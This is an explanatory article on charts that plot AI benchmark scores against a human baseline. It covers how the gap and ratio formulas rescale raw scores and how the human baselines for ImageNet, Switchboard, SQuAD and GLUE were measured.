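# Charts of AI benchmark scores relative to human performance: how they are built and what they show about progress

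## Charts that compare AI test scores with human performance

Charts of AI benchmark scores relative to human performance are line graphs that put the results of many AI tests on one scale, with a horizontal line marking the human level. Each test has its own line, which starts low and rises as AI systems improve, and most of these lines end near or above the human line. The rise takes a decade or more on the oldest tests but a few years or less on newer ones, so the right side of the chart has many steep lines.

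Two families of these charts circulate widely. One derives from a chart that researchers at Facebook AI Research and several universities drew in 2021. The other comes from the AI Index, Stanford University's yearly statistical report on AI. Journalists, a bank and an international panel of scientists have used charts from one family or the other to illustrate how fast AI is improving.

### What a line on the chart is

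A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. MNIST, one of the oldest on these charts, consists of pictures of handwritten digits, and a system scores by naming the digits correctly. Because the items stay the same, researchers in different laboratories and different years can compare their results.

The state of the art on a benchmark is the best score that anyone has reported by a given date. Each series, or line on the chart, shows the state of the art over time. Neighbouring points on a series often belong to different systems from different laboratories, so a rising line does not necessarily show any single system improving.

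The human baseline is the one number that represents human performance on a benchmark. It usually comes from giving some people the test, or a sample of it, and recording their scores. The people tested differ greatly from one benchmark to the next, but the charts don't show these differences. Chart makers rescale each benchmark's scores so that all the human baselines fall at the same height and form one straight line.

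### The 2021 figure and what it was for

The first chart of the older type is on the opening page of *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), a paper about a new way of testing language systems. It plots six series: MNIST, the speech test Switchboard, the photograph test ImageNet, two versions of the reading test SQuAD, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. The first result on each benchmark is set at minus one and human performance at zero. Kiela and colleagues wrote that machine learning models used to take decades to pass estimates of human performance, but now routinely did so within a few years on newer datasets.

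They counted this as real progress, but they included the figure to support their complaint that fixed tests quickly become too easy and that a system scoring above the human line may still be poor at what the test was meant to measure. They give GLUE as an example of a test that became too easy. Its creators had thought that solving it was beyond the methods of the day, but models passed the human score in about a year. By 2021 models had also outscored humans on SuperGLUE, the harder test that replaced it.

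For the other half of the complaint, Kiela and colleagues pointed to many studies of simple challenge examples. Adding one sentence to a passage could fool a system that answers questions about it, and changing a single character could mislead a text classifier. The most striking numbers come from a task in which a system reads two statements and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Systems that scored above 90% on the two standard benchmarks for this task scored no higher than 50% on later rounds of a benchmark called ANLI, where guessing would give about a third. People wrote the ANLI items to trip up a model, so a low score there does not estimate how well a system handles ordinary sentences. Kiela and colleagues said openly that they cared more about the worst case than the average one. The result does establish that a system can score above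 the human line on the standard test and still fail on items that other people have checked and found sound.

The proposed remedy was Dynabench, a website where people try to write examples that a current model gets wrong. Other people then check that the examples are fair. Researchers use the collected examples to test models and train better ones, and the next round uses the stronger model. The figure of steep lines supported the case for Dynabench by showing how quickly models had matched human scores on fixed tests. The surrounding text explained why this was a problem, but most people who later reused the figure omitted that explanation.

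### Later versions

In *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023), a post on the blog of Contextual AI, a company that builds language-model products for businesses, Kiela and three co-authors called their earlier plot "hopelessly outdated" and redrew it. They added tests for language models, including the exam-style MMLU, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and the programming exercises of HumanEval. People who share the chart seldom mention that the newer curves were slightly less steep than the ones just before them, because after the language model GPT-3 researchers had begun to test models with few or no worked examples. Looking at all the benchmarks together, Kiela and his co-authors still saw them going from introduction to solution at a very different rate than in the past.

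The post also says that "key scientists and publications" had since used the 2021 figure to demonstrate accelerating progress in AI. One example is a 2022 article in the journal *Science*. The post does not object to this use, although it opens by saying that the ability to gauge what AI can do "has never been worse".

Contextual AI described the benchmarks on the figure as "saturating", by which it meant that the best systems were starting to surpass human performance. This is the loose sense of the word. In the strict sense, a benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best systems from one another. A benchmark can meet one definition without meeting the other. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and found no agreed definition in the field. They used the strict sense and left human baselines out of their definition.

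The paper's saturation index is based on the gap between the best model's score and the fifth-best model's. This gap is divided by its standard error, roughly the difference that luck in the choice of test items could produce, to give R. The index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the top five models are tied and close to 0 when they are well apart. Suppose a test has 10,000 items and a human baseline of 70%, and the best model scores 90% and the fifth 75%. All five models are above the human baseline, yet the index is below 0.001 because their scores are still clearly different. Now suppose the baseline is 95%, and the best model scores 90% and the fifth 88%. No model has reached human level, but the index is about 0.8, which the paper classes as high.

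By this measure, Akhtar and colleagues found 29 of the 60 benchmarks saturated. That count depends on how they treat test size. To stop very large tests from dominating, they replace the number of items with its square root, so 10,000 items count as 100. Without that step, the index in the second example falls practically to zero. They found that using the full number of items hardly changes the ranking of benchmarks, but that only 18% of benchmarks stay in the same category. The ranking is therefore fairly robust, but the finding that nearly half the benchmarks are saturated is much less so.

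*TIME* published a version of the chart in August 2023, in *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall, 2023). The chart had a headline to the effect that AI had surpassed humans at a number of tasks and was passing them at new ones at an increasing rate. Henshall attributes progress to more computing power, more data and better algorithms, and reports that most people working in AI expected no slowdown soon. The article does not discuss the complaint about fixed tests.

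Our World in Data's version, *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*, plots twelve benchmarks from 1998 to 2023, with human performance set at zero and each benchmark's starting score at minus 100. It labels the benchmarks by ability, such as "reading comprehension", whereas the original figure labelled them by test. The page was still online in December 2026, but it had last been updated in April 2024 and showed no results after 2023. The next update was due in January 2027.

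### The Stanford figure

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes a separate chart that uses a different scale. The version in its *AI Index Report 2026* includes eleven benchmarks and covers 2012 to 2025. For each benchmark and year, it shows the best model's score as a percentage of the human baseline, so 100% equals the baseline and 105% is 5% above it. Only four of the eleven benchmarks also appear in the Our World in Data chart.

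| Benchmark | What a system has to do | Our World in Data | Stanford HAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Recognise handwritten digits | yes | |
| Switchboard | Transcribe recorded telephone conversations | yes | |
| ImageNet | Name the object in a photograph | yes | yes |
| SQuAD 1.1 | Answer questions about a passage, using words from it | yes | |
| SQuAD 2.0 | The same, with some unanswerable questions mixed in | yes | yes |
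| GLUE | Do a range of short language tasks | yes | |
| SuperGLUE | Do a harder set of language tasks | yes | yes |
| HellaSwag | Choose the likely continuation of a scene | yes | |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions in many subjects | yes | yes |
| BBH | Solve tasks on which earlier models fell short of people | yes | |
| HumanEval | Write short programs | yes | |
| GSM8K | Solve grade-school word problems | yes | |
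| VQA | Answer questions about images | | yes |
| MATH | Solve competition mathematics problems | | yes |
| AIME | Solve problems from a harder school competition | | yes |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | | yes |
| MMMU | Answer college-level questions that combine text and images | | yes |
| OSWorld | Carry out tasks on a computer | | yes |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | | yes |

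In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI places the best systems at or above the human baseline on long-running tests such as ImageNet, SuperGLUE and MMLU, and reports that scores on GPQA Diamond, MMMU and AIME have reached or approached it since the previous edition. Two lines on the chart were still below the baseline at the end of 2025. OSWorld accuracy had risen from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within six percentage points of human performance, and SWE-bench Verified scores had risen in one year from about 60% of the baseline to nearly 100%. Stanford HAI writes of these two that "the pace of improvement is rapidly accelerating".

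The makers also warn that the figure covers only tasks that allow structured scoring and may miss much of what real-world use requires. They use "saturation" in the strict sense, to mean scores so high that the test no longer distinguishes between models.

Stanford HAI's summary of the report for a wider audience, *Inside the AI Index* (2026), is somewhat less careful. It says frontier models "meet or exceed human capabilities" on tasks such as PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics, while the report made the narrower claim that models were reaching or approaching a human benchmark.

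### How readers use the charts

The most official use of such a chart is in the international scientific assessment of AI safety that governments commissioned after the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Its interim version, published by the UK government in May 2024 as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, added newer tests to the six series in the 2021 figure. The chart illustrates a section whose heading begins with the claim that general-purpose AI "has advanced increasingly rapidly". The same section warns that benchmarks are highly limited compared with real tasks and that some models had accidentally trained on the answers. Read through its second page, the section gives a fair picture.

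The full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reprinted a version of the chart, with a caption about models that went from poor results to surpassing human subjects "who are often experts" within a short period. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) replaced it with a chart of scores from the research group Epoch AI on four demanding tests in programming, mathematics and science. Its text still describes AI as matching or exceeding experts on a growing range of standardised tests, but also describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and performance in real conditions.

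Shorter formats usually omit caveats of this kind. In December 2025 the Japanese bank MUFG used the 2025 edition of the Stanford figure as a "chart of the day". Its version, titled *Select AI index technical performance benchmarks vs. human performance*, divides the time axis into 2015–2019 and 2020–2024. From this set of test results, MUFG draws a conclusion about AI as a whole, telling clients that AI advancements "have accelerated in the post-COVID period".

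In 2024, *Nature* reported on that year's AI Index under the headline "AI now beats humans at basic tasks" and printed a graph to support it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell titled a reply with the same headline, followed by "Really?" Mitchell accepted that the progress was amazing but objected to inferring a general ability from a test score. A benchmark with "reading comprehension" in its name does not necessarily measure reading comprehension in general, so a system can beat people on the benchmark without being better than them at reading comprehension.

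### Three claims to test

The *Nature* headline is the clearest example of the claim that AI is above human level at the abilities the lines are named after. Henshall also writes that AI can recognise images and speech better than humans. Whether the claim holds depends on who set each human baseline and what the test items involve.

Plotting the lines on the same axes suggests that they can be compared with one another, though people seldom say so. Someone who sees the MMLU line above the human level and the OSWorld line below it will naturally conclude that AI is better at exams than at using a computer, and judge roughly how large the gap is. This comparison is valid only if a point of vertical distance means the same thing on both tests.

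MUFG concluded from one family of charts that progress is accelerating, and *TIME* concluded the same from the other. This conclusion depends on the claim about comparability, since a two-year climb is faster than a fifteen-year climb only if both cover about the same distance. If the distances differ, the steep lines are much weaker evidence of acceleration. AI progress could still be accelerating, but the evidence would have to come from other measurements.

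## How raw scores are turned into distance from the human line

The raw scores behind these lines are in different units. An MMLU score is the percentage of questions a system answers correctly, while a SuperGLUE score is an average over eight tasks, some with their own scoring rules. For Switchboard, researchers usually report the percentage of words the system gets wrong, so a lower number is better. To plot these scores on one chart, chart makers convert each one with a short formula.

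The formulas use up to three numbers per benchmark: the AI system's raw score (X), the human baseline (H), and the starting score (S), which is the first AI score plotted.

### The gap score and the ratio score

The charts that descend from the 2021 figure use what can be called a gap score. Contextual AI spells out the formula:

gap score = (X − H) / |S − H|

The vertical bars mean "ignore the minus sign", so the denominator is the size of the gap between the first AI score, S, and the human baseline, H. Contextual AI uses the best AI result in the paper that introduced the benchmark as S. The formula puts S at −1 and H at 0, as in the 2021 figure, and a score halfway between them at −0.5.

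Our World in Data multiplies the result by 100. The version in *TIME* also adds 100, so that its lines start at 0% and human level is 100%. These changes affect only the numbers on the axis.

The Stanford chart uses a ratio score:

ratio score = X / H

*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) used this scale before the chart was made, plotting results on the earlier GLUE test with human performance set at 1.0. The best system at the time scored 88.4 points, compared with 87.1 for people, which put it at 1.015 on the scale.

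Human level is 100% both in *TIME* and on the Stanford chart, but percentages below that mean different things. A value of 50% means halfway from the starting score to the human baseline in *TIME*, and half the human raw score on the Stanford chart. For MMLU, with a starting score of 48.9 and a human baseline of 89.8, 50% is a raw score of about 69 in *TIME* and about 45 on the Stanford chart.

Both formulas convert raw scores to percentages on a linear scale, with human performance at 100%. The ratio score places 0% at a raw score of zero, while the *TIME* version of the gap score places it at S.

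### The precedent in Atari games

The method became familiar through Atari 2600 video games, which researchers used to test programs that learn by trial and error. Score ranges vary widely between games. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (Fan, 2021) gives a range of −21 to 21 for Pong and 0 to 999,900 for Chopper Command, so a plain average over many games would mostly reflect Chopper Command. Fan credits a 2013 paper by Bellemare and colleagues with the idea of normalizing the scores before averaging them.

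In 2015 the company DeepMind used a human-normalized score to present DQN, a program that learned 49 games from the screen image and the score. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, give the formula:

human-normalized score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

Random button-pressing scores 0% and a professional games tester scores 100%. On this scale DQN exceeded 75% in more than half the games.

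A small gap between random and human scores produces very large percentages. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) report the raw scores of an improved program. In Boxing, random play scored 0.1, the human tester 4.3 and the program 81.7. Because the gap between random and human play is only 4.2 points, the program gets 1,943%. In Pong, the gap is 30 points, so the program gets only 139% for scoring 21.0, the highest score the game allows. The perfect Pong score therefore appears about one-fourteenth as high on the chart as the good Boxing score.

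The percentage also depends on which human score is used as the reference. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists a human Boxing score of 12.1 instead of 4.3. With that value, the same 81.7 points would convert to 680%.

Some researchers cap normalized scores. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents tune the settings of other programs, keeps every score between −1 and 1 so that tasks with a small gap can't dominate the average. Fan objects that caps hide how good a program is once it has passed the limit.

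The best-known objection to the Atari scale was that its human testers were weak. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) looked up the human world records for 58 games and scored them with the usual formula. The median record was about 4,400%. Rainbow, the leading program of the time, had a median of about 200%, above the testers' 100% but far below the records. When the record was set as 100% instead, Rainbow's published results had a median of 4.2%, and it beat the record in two games.

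Record holders had played for hours, while the programs usually had 30 minutes per game, but this difference explains little of Rainbow's gap. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow without the limit, its median rose only from 2.6% to 2.8% of the record scale. A record is a poor measure of ordinary human skill, but "superhuman" suggests better than the best people, and a score of 200% against one tester didn't establish that.

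Programs have since improved greatly, but the two scales still disagree. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the program LBC an average of 11,236% against the usual human reference and 76.67% on a capped scale based on world records. Both figures are calculated correctly, but they measure different things, and either can be called "human-normalized."

### Two tests on three scales

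Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, which contains all the numbers needed for a worked example. They tested several systems on four-option questions, where guessing gets 25% right, and estimated expert-level accuracy at 89.8%. Wang and colleagues happened to report the same overall human score, 89.8, on SuperGLUE. The two tests therefore have the same human baseline, but chance and the first AI systems scored differently on each.

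The table below applies three formulas to both. The Atari-style column measures from chance level, the score that needs no skill, to the human baseline. For SuperGLUE, chance level here is the score of a program that always gives the most frequent answer. The starting score is the best AI result in each paper, following Contextual AI's rule.

| Test | Result | Raw score | Gap score | Ratio score | Atari-style score |
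|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Guessing | 25.0 | −1.58 | 27.8% | 0% |
| MMLU | GPT-2 | 32.4 | −1.40 | 36.1% | 11.4% |
| MMLU | GPT-3 | 43.9 | −1.12 | 48.9% | 29.2% |
| MMLU | UnifiedQA (starting score) | 48.9 | −1.00 | 54.5% | 36.9% |
| MMLU | Human baseline | 89.8 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| MMLU | Every answer correct | 100 | +0.25 | 111.4% | 115.7% |
| SuperGLUE | Most frequent answer | 47.1 | −2.33 | 52.4% | 0% |
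| SuperGLUE | BERT++ (starting score) | 71.5 | −1.00 | 79.6% | 57.1% |
| SuperGLUE | Human baseline | 89.8 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| SuperGLUE | Every answer correct | 100 | +0.56 | 111.4% | 123.9% |

The ratio score includes credit for guessing. On MMLU, a program that picks answers at random scores 25 / 89.8, or about 28% of the human baseline. MUFG's redrawing of the Stanford chart labels the first MMLU point 36%, which matches GPT-2's result. Measured from the guessing score, GPT-2 was about a ninth of the way to expert level, though a reader would naturally take the label to mean it was more than a third of the way.

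Guessing alone gives a system a relative score equal to the chance level divided by H, which varies from test to test. On a yes-or-no test with a human baseline of 90%, random guessing scores 56% of that baseline. Guessing scores almost nothing when a system has to write out its own answer, which is why the competition mathematics line on MUFG's chart can begin at 8%.

Equal heights on the chart can therefore represent very different achievements. A raw score of 47.1 is 52.4% of the human baseline on both SuperGLUE and MMLU, but a program can earn that score on SuperGLUE without reading the questions, while the same score on MMLU would have beaten GPT-3.

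*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) corrects for chance with the formula (a − b) / (1 − b), where a is accuracy as a fraction and b is the accuracy of the best constant answer. This maps chance to 0 and a perfect score to 1. The formula doesn't include human performance, so a chart using it would need a separate human line for each test and would lose the single horizontal line that is much of these charts' appeal.

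Guessing earns no credit on the gap score, since chance normally falls below the start of the line. But the score doesn't show how much the first system could already do. The SuperGLUE and MMLU lines both begin at −1, although BERT++ had already covered 57% of the distance from the constant answer to the human baseline when SuperGLUE came out, and UnifiedQA had covered 37% of the distance from guessing to the human baseline on MMLU.

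### How far above the human line a series can rise

A test score can't exceed 100%, so every series has a maximum height, which is 100 / H on the ratio scale and (100 − H) / |S − H| on the gap scale.

MMLU and SuperGLUE share a human baseline, so a perfect score on either appears as 111.4% on a ratio chart. On a gap chart, a perfect score appears as +0.56 for SuperGLUE and +0.25 for MMLU, although both beat the human baseline by the same 10.2 points. The values differ because the first systems tested on MMLU scored further below that baseline. A reader who doesn't know this might conclude that AI had outdone people by twice as much on SuperGLUE.

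Ratio charts have the same problem when human baselines differ. Stanford HAI reports that human experts with a 15-minute limit scored 53.7% on LongBench v2, a test of questions about long documents, so a perfect score would be 186% of the human baseline. On Video-MMMU, which tests questions about educational videos, the human baseline is 74.4%, so the maximum is 134% of the baseline. Stanford's combined chart leaves out both tests but includes OSWorld, which has a human baseline of about 72%. The OSWorld line could in principle reach almost 140%, but the chart's axis ends at 120%.

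Wrong answer keys can keep the highest attainable score below these figures. The limit on scores also explains why many lines rise steeply, cross the human level and flatten just above it. A human baseline of 90% leaves very little room on the test, so the line would flatten there however fast the systems were improving. The flattening does not by itself show that AI progress slowed at about the human level.

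A height of 105% on the ratio scale also means different things on different tests. On MMLU, it requires a raw score of 94.3%, which is an error rate of 5.7%, 44% lower than the human rate of 10.2%. On LongBench v2, it requires a raw score of 56.4%, which is an error rate of 43.6%, about 6% lower than the human rate of 46.3%. No system can reach 105% on a test where people score above 95.2%.

### Scores where lower is better

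Researchers often report results on older benchmarks, such as MNIST and Switchboard, as error rates. Suppose people make errors on 5% of the items and the first AI system on 25%. Putting these rates directly into the gap formula gives the first system (25 − 5) / 20 = +1, and the line falls towards the human level from above as systems improve.

The vertical bars in the denominator cause this. Without them, and with the denominator written as H − S, the formula would give −1 at the start for both accuracies and error rates. With the bars, using error rates requires converting them to accuracies first or flipping the sign. Contextual AI's explanation doesn't mention this step, but the makers presumably took it, since they set every starting point at −1. *AgentHPOBench* states as a rule that all measures should be converted so that larger is better before they are normalized.

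Once the sign is set so that better performance scores higher, the gap score is the same whether it is calculated from errors or correct answers. A system with a 10% error rate gets −0.25 either way. The ratio score depends on which measure is used. The same system has 90% accuracy against 95% for people, which is about 95% of the human baseline. But it makes twice as many errors as people do, so its score could equally be given as 50%.

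MUFG's version of the Stanford chart labels the first image-classification point 99%, just below the human line. If people were right 95% of the time, a system at 99% of their accuracy would still make about a fifth more mistakes than people. That is probably close enough to human performance for sorting holiday photographs, but the extra mistakes might matter a good deal for reading medical scans.

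Some newer tests measure effort instead of correctness. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) asks AI systems to work out how unfamiliar game-like environments behave, and compares the number of actions a system takes with the number a person needs. Fewer actions are better, so this score must also be inverted for "above human" to mean "better than human".

### How the starting score changes the slope

On a gap chart, each raw point raises the line by 1 / |S − H|, where S is the starting score and H is the human score. A higher starting score narrows the gap, so the same raw gain looks larger on the chart.

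The slope of an MMLU chart depends on which system provides the starting score. Hendrycks and colleagues tested two possible starting points in the same paper, GPT-2 (32.4%) and UnifiedQA (48.9%). Suppose two later systems score 60% and 80%, a year apart. Each line's rise over that year is the 20-point gain divided by the gap between its starting score and the human score. The line rises by 20 / 40.9, or 0.49, if it starts from UnifiedQA's score, and by 20 / 57.4, or 0.35, if it starts from GPT-2's. The first line is 40% steeper even though the later systems and dates are the same.

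Every line rises exactly one unit between −1 and 0, regardless of the raw distance it covers, so its average slope over that climb is one divided by the number of years it took. If AI systems gained a steady 10 raw points a year on both MMLU and SuperGLUE, they would need 4.1 years to go from 48.9 to 89.8 on MMLU and only 1.8 years to go from 71.5 to 89.8 on SuperGLUE. The SuperGLUE line would look more than twice as steep, although raw scores rose at the same rate on both tests. The starting score depends on which items the designers kept and which AI systems existed when they published.

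A ratio chart would show these two lines both rising about 11 percentage points a year, because its slope depends on H but not on S. On LongBench v2, where the human baseline is low, the same 10 raw points a year would be nearly 19 percentage points a year.

The date on which a system first matches the human baseline is the same under every formula, because it is when the system's score, X, reaches the human score, H. So the arithmetic alone didn't produce the finding that AI systems reached human scores in fewer years on newer benchmarks. But it did make those shorter times look like faster progress, without any check that scores had equally far to rise on each benchmark.

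### What the rescaling lines up

The gap score aligns all series at both the first AI score and the human baseline. The ratio score aligns them at the human baseline and at a raw score of zero, but in practice only the human baseline is useful, because a program that knows nothing will score well above zero on a multiple-choice test.

Within a single series, both formulas keep the results in the same order, and a gain twice as large as another in raw points is still twice as large on the chart. Comparing heights on different lines can be misleading. A gap score of −0.5 means about 69% on MMLU and about 81% on SuperGLUE, but the formula does not ensure that those two scores are equally hard to reach or equally far from human ability. Even on one test, gaining five raw points near the top may take more improvement than gaining five in the middle.

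The fixed points on an AI chart are the scores of a starting system and a group of people, and both differ from test to test. The scaled scores alone therefore can't show that a system at −0.2 on MMLU is closer to human level than one at −0.4 on SuperGLUE. That claim needs evidence from outside the two formulas, such as the results of many systems that were run on both tests.

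## Human baselines in the older series, from MNIST to SuperGLUE

The human line is based on different people for each benchmark. On ImageNet it is the score of one person who practised for the test. On Switchboard it comes from a professional transcriber and a checker, and on GLUE mostly from the majority opinion of five online workers. Kiela and colleagues acknowledged the problem in passing in 2021, writing that models beat people "according to the narrow criteria used to define human performance".

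The table lists the main measurements. Crowd workers do small paid tasks through websites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. F1 is a score out of 100 that gives partial credit when an answer shares some words with the correct one.

| Benchmark | People | Items | How researchers combined the answers | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (2014) | One annotator who had practised on 500 images | 1,500 images | One person's score | 5.1% error |
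| Switchboard (2016) | Professional transcribers | Whole test, about two hours of calls | A second listener corrected the first | 5.9% error |
| Switchboard (2017) | Three professional transcribers and a senior checker | Same test | Best of the three after checking | 5.1% error |
| SQuAD 1.1 | Crowd workers | All test questions | One worker's answer marked against other workers' answers | 86.8 F1, later 91.2 |
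| SQuAD 2.0 | Crowd workers | All test questions | Majority vote of 4.8 answers on average | Just under 89.5 F1 |
| GLUE | Crowd workers with 20 practice examples | Up to 500 per task | Majority vote of five in almost every task | 87.1 average |
| SuperGLUE | Mostly crowd workers | 100 to 10,000 per task | Majority vote in most tasks, an average in one | 89.8 average |

Two older series are missing from the table. For MNIST, the caption of the 2021 figure doesn't identify the people who read the digits or give their score. On HellaSwag, people score above 95%, partly because of how the designers selected the wrong endings and the crowd workers. *HellaSwag* (2019) describes how workers picked the real ending of a scene from a list that also held machine-written endings. The designers replaced wrong endings that confused workers, kept the three that workers found least convincing, and dropped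 workers who tended to prefer the machine's endings.

### One trained annotator on ImageNet

In the ImageNet contest, a system names up to five of 1,000 categories for each photograph, and is correct if the official label is among them. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes how two people took the same test, using a list of all the categories with 13 example pictures for each. They needed about a minute per photograph, though some breeds of dog, bird or monkey took several minutes.

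Untrained people often missed the right category because they didn't know it existed, so the organisers relied on annotators who had practised. The first practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 and got 5.1% of them wrong. GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 contest, got 6.8% of the same images wrong. The second annotator practised on 100 images, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong, against GoogLeNet's 5.8%. Almost half of the second annotator's mistakes came from overlooking the right category in the list.

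The 5.1% error rate that people usually quote as human performance on ImageNet is therefore the score of the better of two people. A chart that used the other person's score would show AI passing human level in 2013, when the best contest entry had an error rate of 11.2%, whereas AI had still not passed the better person's score in 2014. The organisers also calculated a third figure from 204 images that both people had labelled, counting an error only when both were wrong. This happened on five images, which gives an error rate of 2.4%, about half of GoogLeNet's 4.9% on the same images.

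The margin of sampling error is about one percentage point either way on the first annotator's score and about four on the second's, which isn't enough to explain the difference between them.

Later researchers rechecked ImageNet's labels. For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), five raters judged each proposed label on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. The researchers combined the ratings using a method that estimates each rater's reliability, after finding that a simple majority vote did worse. This left 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures, and the researchers discarded the other 3,163 pictures because they had no labels left. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) cites another relabelling effort, which found more than one valid label on roughly a fifth of images. For example, a photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a screen, but the original label names only one of them.

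The old human score doesn't apply to the new labels. The 2020 scoring counts only a system's first answer and accepts any valid label, whereas the 2014 annotators had five guesses at a single label. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) also counts an answer as correct if reviewers marked it as unclear.

Better labels would probably have changed the first annotator's 5.1% error rate by only about one percentage point. The organisers attributed 12 of that annotator's roughly 76 errors to pictures with several objects, and they found about five wrong labels among the 1,500 images. Using the other annotator's error rate as the baseline changes it by seven points.

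### Three human error rates for Switchboard

The Switchboard calls are conversations between strangers. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words in a reference transcript. People also wrote the reference transcript, and as *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) points out, conversational speech has no objectively correct version apart from human transcription. A human error rate on this test therefore measures how much one set of transcribers differs from another.

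For years researchers quoted a human error rate of 4% for transcribing telephone conversations, as in *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015). In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) found that the only source for this number was a "personal communication". Microsoft, where they worked, was sending recordings to a transcription company every week, and one week the team added the test recordings "without further comment". One person transcribed each recording and a second person corrected it, which gave an error rate of 5.9%. Microsoft's newest system had an error rate of 5.8%, and the team announced that it had reached human parity.

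The test contains about 21,400 words, so the machine led by about 21 words. Stolcke and Droppo, who had both been on the Microsoft team, reported in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) that the difference was not statistically significant.

Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, thought Microsoft's human error rate of 5.9% was rather high and ran their own measurement for IBM. Three transcribers worked independently, listening to the audio three or four times, and a senior transcriber then checked their work. The checked transcripts had error rates of 5.1%, 5.2% and 5.6%, and they used the lowest as the human figure. IBM's own system had an error rate of 5.5%, so they concluded that parity on Switchboard was attainable but "not achieved yet", although the system had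 already passed Microsoft's human baseline.

Stolcke and Droppo accepted that IBM had tried much harder to find the limits of human accuracy, but noted that it had picked its best transcriber by their scores on the test itself. More transcribers, or transcribers who could discuss their disagreements, would lower the human error rate further, and it is hard to say where to stop. "Human performance" could reasonably mean either the ordinary commercial transcription that Microsoft measured or the careful transcription by selected people that IBM measured.

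The two teams' human error rates differed far more on CallHome, a companion test of calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft's transcribers had an error rate of 11.3%, while IBM's best had 6.8%. One likely reason is that IBM's transcribers could hear the whole conversation, while Microsoft's heard short, separate segments from one speaker, as its system did. That system's error rate was 11.0%, slightly lower than the Microsoft transcribers' rate. Saon and colleagues, whose system had an error rate of 10.3%, called parity on CallHome "a distant dream".

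The date when AI reached human level on Switchboard depends on which human error rate the chart uses. It is 2016 if the rate is 5.9%, and some time between IBM's paper of March 2017 and 2022 if the rate is 5.1%. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) gave 4.3% as the best published result, which was still above the older human estimate of 4%. Nobody has produced the data behind that estimate, but it may be about right, because very careful transcribers of similar recordings disagreed with each other on 4.1% to 4.5% of words.

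### SQuAD and disagreement between workers

For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) collected at least three answers to each test question from crowd workers, who highlighted the answer in a Wikipedia passage. The researchers calculated a human score by marking the second answer against the others, as if a system had given it. The human score went down whenever the workers highlighted different words, even if both answers were sensible.

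Rajpurkar and colleagues give the example of "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". Under the stricter of SQuAD's two measures, exact match, the shorter answer scores zero against the longer one. The other measure is F1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the answer's words that also appear in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the answer. SQuAD's scoring ignores "the", so the short answer has two words and the long one has four. Both words of the short answer appear in the long one, so P is 1, R is 0.5 and F1 is 67%. Most mismatches were of this kind, and few were real disagreements about the answer. On the test questions, humans scored 77.0% for exact match and 86.8% for F1.

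This method also gives machines a small advantage. A system's answer gets its highest score against any of the reference answers. The human answer is one of those references, so it has one fewer to match.

Other human scores have been published for the same benchmark. Rajpurkar and colleagues measured 90.5 F1 on a second set of questions, the development set. *NewsQA* (2016) reports 80.7, using a different method. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives 91.2, the figure that later became standard. In late 2016 the best published system scored 77.8, about 13 points below the 90.5 but only 3 below the 80.7. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) uses the 91.2 and reports that systems passed it in September 2018. It also describes the human test as multiple choice, although the workers were given no options.

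*Know What You Don't Know* (2018), the paper that introduced SQuAD 2.0, says that the earlier SQuAD procedure probably underestimated human accuracy because it used a single person's answers. The human baseline for SQuAD 2.0 instead uses the majority answer from an average of 4.8 answers per question. The two SQuAD lines on the charts are therefore measured against different kinds of human baseline.

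### Short training and small samples in GLUE and SuperGLUE

Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured the GLUE baseline and called it a conservative estimate. Their crowd workers read brief instructions, practised on 20 examples per task and then labelled up to 500 items. In judging whether sentences are grammatical, the crowd workers scored 66.4, while linguistics PhD students in an earlier study had scored 71.3. The best AI system at the time scored 65.4, one point behind the crowd workers and about six behind the students.

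Some low human scores came from unclear rules. One GLUE task is to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The workers were right 80.4% of the time and the language model BERT 89.3%. But BERT had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs, which could teach it what the makers of the dataset counted as the same meaning. When Nangia and Bowman trained it on only 500 pairs, its score fell to 75.4%, below the workers' score.

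On the items where all five workers agreed, the human average rose from 87.1 to 93.7, while BERT's rose only from 80.5 to 83.5. This subset favours people because it leaves out the items that divided them, but the result still suggests that ambiguous items lowered the workers' scores more than BERT's.

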